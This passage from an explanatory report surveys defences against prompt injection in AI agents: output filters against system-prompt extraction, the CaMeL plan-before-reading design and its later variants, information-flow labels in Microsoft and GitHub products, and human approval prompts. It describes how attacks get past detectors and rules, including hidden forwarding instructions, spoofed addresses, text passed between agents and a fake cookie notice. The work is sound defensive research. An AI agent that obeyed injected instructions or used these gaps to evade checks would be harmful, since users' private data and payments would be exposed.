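INFUSE did not include the newest models, which may be more robust. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the successor, Mythos 5.1, as the company's most robust model so far on a similar external benchmark. These results suggest progress, but even a record low rate can be too high for an agent that handles money and reads messages from thousands of strangers.

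Nguyen and colleagues also compared defences on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable and attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. Two separate safety models, designed mainly for chatbots, reduced the rate only to about 44%. Marking where outside text began and ended reduced it to 25.7%, and explicit warnings against following injected instructions reduced it to 14.3%. Rewording the outside text lowered the average to 41.9%, but made attacks on two of the five models slightly more successful.

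The simple warnings did best, but the attacks were not designed to overcome them. Adaptive attacks usually defeated Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which also work by changing the prompt, so the 14.3% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan.

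## Checks made by ordinary code outside the model

The detectors and second runs in the last section depend on a language model reading the attacker's text, so a well-chosen text can mislead them. A fixed rule in ordinary program code can search a reply for a password or compare a payment's recipient with a list without interpreting the text, so it reports any match regardless of what else the text says. Such a rule is therefore unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the model, but it can check only what a programmer has specified in advance.

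### A filter for known secrets

Developers sometimes put access codes in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract three such secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro under nine configurations, with more than 20,000 attacks in total. A separate program, also running on Gemini, wrote ten attacks per round, read the replies and improved its most successful attempts.

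| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening users' messages with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Orders never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All five of these defences together | None in 500 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
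| All five and the output filter | None in 500 |

Each of the first five defences eventually failed when used alone. The output filter, which is application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, stopped every attack in repeated runs, with and without the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

The five defences together, without the filter, worked better than the paper's summary suggests. The chatbot leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.3, so the leaks can only have been fragments, such as the chatbot's name or a few phrases of its instructions.

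This task suited a filter unusually well because the secrets were a short list of known strings, whereas the patterns that screened users' messages had to cover every way of asking for them. The result was also close to guaranteed, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching replies for much the same text that the filter blocked. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Some of the authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of security testing.

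The paper also recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt and letting ordinary software use them when needed. This is even safer, because a model can't output a secret it has never received.

### Planning before reading

Most harmful actions don't contain a forbidden string. An email to an unfamiliar address, for example, may be data theft or what the user wanted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) therefore proposes CaMeL, a design that checks where the data in an action came from.

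It builds on an idea from 2023 by the programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and in what order.
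2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter gives that text to a second model, which cannot call tools. This reading model returns a value, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their restrictions.
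5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies fixed rules to the tags. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asks for in his last email, at the address he gives there." The plan might look like this:

| Step | Carried out by | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Bob's last email | Email tool | Outside text |
| Find the document's name in it | Reading model | Outside text |
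| Find the address in it | Reading model | Outside text |
| Fetch the document | File tool | The user's files, chosen by outside text |
| Send the document to the address | Email tool, if the rules allow it | |

If an attacker hides an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox, the plan doesn't change, because the planning model finished it before the system opened the email. The reading model also has no tool for forwarding anything.

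The attacker could instead make the reading model return a false address. Willison's original design would have sent the document there. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the email, and a rule can allow sending only to recipients the user already trusts. For any other address, the interpreter asks the user first.

An attacker might also substitute the name of a confidential document. A rule can block the message if the document's tag doesn't list Bob as a reader, but if Bob is allowed to read it, the wrong document goes out.

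### Limiting damage without detecting corruption

The interpreter would also pause for confirmation if the email were genuine and Bob had changed his address, so the pause does not show that the address is false. A vote is meant to identify the channel that is wrong, while CaMeL treats all outside text as possibly wrong and limits what it can cause.

This makes the attacker's choice of words much less important. Adaptive attacks defeated the learned detectors by finding text that the detectors classified as harmless, but CaMeL's rules depend on the user's request, the tags and the interpreter rather than on how the text looks. The attacker must not control these parts of the system, just as an attacker on a power grid must not control the meters that the operator depends on.

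*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its injections based on how often they worked. On a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, a learned detector, the attack success rate rose from 0% with a fixed attack to 28% with the automated one. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The attacker had only six rounds for each target, so the test was much weaker than the searches of up to 800 attempts by Nasr and colleagues.

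Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that most of the evidence for such designs comes from fixed attacks. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model helps to write. On a small Qwen model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one handwritten version of that attack, and it may have been weak.

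### Tasks the agent no longer completes

CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, which was also used to test MELON, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who quote these figures from the original paper, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Later tests found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

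Differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The planning model writes its program before seeing what any tool returns, so it needs the format of the results in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these formats to the tools' descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done.

CaMeL's effect on task completion also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan too early. When a result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can only follow paths that the planning model anticipated.

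Benchmarks with predictable tasks can hide this drawback. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended tasks, where the agent has to respond to changing circumstances. With each defence tested on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended.

Computer screens are even harder to predict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that click and type. The planning model writes a program with branches for situations the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. The agents reached at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended agents.

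### Passing text between agents

A system can lose CaMeL's protection when one agent delegates work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where an attacker had hidden an instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to the outsider to its plan.

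Each agent had followed CaMeL's design, but the tag showing that the text came from outside disappeared when the coordinator turned the text into a request. The fix was to send trusted instructions and outside data in separate fields and hide the data from the receiving agent's planning model.

They tested both arrangements with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the separate fields. The attacks that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately all worked in the same way as the demonstration. The averages partly reflect weak attacks, since none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

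### Early products

Companies have started using the same principles in products. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, could label data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the toolkit also supports a separate reading model. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental version of the labels that doesn't yet cover every tool.

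These products can let the agent plan as it goes. Copilot CLI, for example, keeps a running label for everything the agent has read. Suppose a stranger posts a message in a public code repository asking the agent to publish files from a private one. Once the agent has read both the untrusted message and the private files, a rule stops it from posting in public. It can still work on either repository separately.

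Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about sales. The label on Priya's email lists Alex and Priya as permitted readers, and the label on Marco's lists Alex and Marco. A reply based on both emails may go only to people on both lists. Alex is the only one, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own.

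Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system can verify, for example, that every path through a plan gets approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a path skips approval, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The check ignores some details of how loops run, so it may reject safe plans.

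### What the rules leave open

False facts can pass through all of these designs. If a retrieved report gives the wrong sales figure, the reading model will probably copy it into the user's summary. The plan is correct and no forbidden action occurs, but the user gets a false answer. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from its goals.

An attacker can also exploit actions that the rules allow. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The attack influenced which branch of the plan the agent took without adding anything to the plan. Using a second model to check the first one's answer was not a reliable defence, because an attacker could alter the image so that the first model gave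 a wrong answer and the second accepted it.

Rules about recipients and readers are of little use here, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen.

The rules, the labels and the code that applies them can also contain mistakes. GitHub's labels treat files in private repositories as trusted, so a file that someone copied there from a web page would probably count as trusted. Users can cause the same problem by pasting outside text into their own requests.

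*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a subtler error in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value keeps its trusted tag even though it reveals the word's absence. This happens because the interpreter tracks only the instructions it carries out, and it skipped the one that would have changed the value.

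The hardest cases are tasks whose next step depends on outside text, such as following a to-do list on a website. Requests of this kind caused MELON's false alarms. The planning model must read the list to write a complete plan, but reading it exposes the model to anything an attacker has added.

Ma and colleagues found that agents were most vulnerable when the user let outside text determine the action. A fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests and about 43% to 64% of the time on others. Progent and similar designs kept the rate at 11% or less, partly because they often limited the agent to reading on these tasks. That is safe, but it may prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

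### Asking a person

When the rules can't determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask the user. As with the red signals at Gothenburg, the action stops until someone has checked it. The check is useful only if the user examines the request, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without examining them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

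The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands but, as Willison points out, missed the other 11%. The check is a learned classifier, so its behaviour isn't fixed the way CaMeL's rules are.

Asking users for approval less often should help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety. Microsoft proposes asking only when the labels indicate a real risk, and showing users where the untrusted data came from or who would gain access to private data. An attacker might still trigger extra questions, for instance by sending many emails that lead to unfamiliar addresses.

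Even a careful user needs information that the attacker hasn't changed. If a supplier's bill is forged, as in the MELON example, a rule about trusted accounts would make the agent ask the user before paying. But a user who checks by opening the bill will see the same false account number and may approve the payment.

Calling the supplier is a separate way to check the account number, because the supplier can read out the correct one from its own records. This works only if the phone number comes from an old contract or another record that the attacker couldn't edit, since a phone number printed on the bill would probably lead back to the attacker.

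This check can fail if the attacker controls the supplier's phone line or works for the supplier. It also fails if the person who answers reads the number from the same forged bill. For many claims on the web, there is nobody suitable to call.

Calls also take time, and a clerk who makes dozens a day may become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Calls are best kept for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as the first payment to a new account.
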